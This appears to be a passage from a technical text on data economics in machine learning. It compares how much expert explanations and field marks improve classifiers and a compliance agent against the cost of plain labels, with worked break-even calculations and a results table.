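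Some of the budget should go to an expert-labeled test set, because model labels can't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. With expert labels on 200 randomly chosen cases, a company can measure an accuracy of 80 percent to within about 5.5 points. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) selected which cases to label instead of sampling them purely at random, and reached the same precision with 23 percent fewer labels on average.

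### When an explanation pays for itself

Suppose a label costs c_L and a reply with an explanation costs c_E, in minutes or money. Let r be the number of labels that would improve the agent as much as one such reply. The explanation is worth buying if

r > c_E / c_L

An explanation that costs three times as much as a label is worth buying only if it replaces more than three labels. If a model could supply those labels just as well, the label cost c_L is the model's price, and the explanation must replace far more labels.

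Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, measured r for an image classifier for 25 bird species. The program found pairs of species that it tended to confuse and asked an amateur bird watcher how they differed. One answer was that a ring-billed gull has a black ring near the tip of its bill, while a California gull has a red spot. The program kept only the body part, "bill". It cropped its training pictures to the bill and trained a small separate classifier for the two species.

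With 375 labelled pictures, the original classifier was right 59.5 percent of the time. Adding 12 explanations raised this to 76.1 percent, and adding 375 more labelled pictures instead raised it to 75.9 percent, so one explanation helped about as much as 30 labels. In a second task, recognising how two people in a photograph are related, one explanation helped about as much as 13 labels.

Liang and colleagues cite studies of other tasks in which an explanation took about twice as long as a label. At that ratio, time spent on explanations was about 15 times as productive as time spent on labels for birds, and 6.5 times for relationships. (The paper reports a sixfold speed-up for birds, which doesn't follow from its own figures of 30 labels per explanation and twice the time.) The bird watcher checked a field guide before writing each answer, so the explanations probably took more than twice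 as long, but they would have saved time as long as each took less than 30 times as long as a label.

Part of the gain came from reorganising the classifier around the confusing pairs. Without the cropped pictures, the reorganised classifier reached 66.5 percent, about the same as adding 125 labels. The content of the 12 explanations accounts for the remaining improvement, which is equivalent to roughly 250 labels, or 21 per explanation. The method also required the bill's location in every training picture, which the dataset already recorded.

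A fixed exchange rate can mislead, because r may fall as the budget grows. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained small classifiers on pictures in which a mark showed the part that justified the label, a simpler kind of explanation than a reason in words. They estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents and a mark 3.6 cents, so both together cost 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone. The table uses their results for simple drawings of foxes and cats. The number of plain labels needed for the same accuracy is interpolated between the training-set sizes they tested.

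| Pictures with labels and marks | Accuracy | Cost | Plain labels for the same accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0% | $2.40 | about 500 | $6.00 |
| 100 | 79.9% | $4.80 | about 770 | $9.20 |
| 300 | 84.8% | $14.40 | about 1,125 | $13.50 |
| 500 | 87.4% | $24.00 | about 1,420 | $17.00 |

Adding marks helped as much as collecting ten times as many labels with the smallest training set, but less than three times as many with the largest. The marks were worth their cost with 100 pictures but not with 300. Tao and Shokri conclude that marks are more cost-efficient than collecting more labels, but their figures support this only for small training sets.

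For ARIA at TikTok Pay, one full reply was worth about two labels. With the earlier hypothetical timings (5 seconds for a verdict and 60 more for a reason) and a reading time of t seconds, full replies break even when

(t + 65) / (t + 5) = 2

which gives t = 55. If the officer needs more than 55 seconds to read a case, full replies are the better purchase. With a summary that takes 20 seconds to read, a full reply costs 3.4 times as much as a label, so labels are better value.

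The experiments differed in more than their experts, so the large gap between 30 labels and two doesn't mean that bird watchers explain better than compliance officers. Liang and colleagues used a classifier with 15 pictures per species, and each explanation applied to every picture of two species. In the compliance experiment, GPT-4o already had considerable knowledge of names before it received any reply, and some of the officers' remarks applied to only one customer.

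ARIA's ratio also comes from a single comparison. It may be lower at 1,000 questions, as with the marked pictures, or higher if later explanations cover rules that the agent learns slowly from labels. To measure it, a company would have to run both versions of the agent at several budgets and record how long each reply took.
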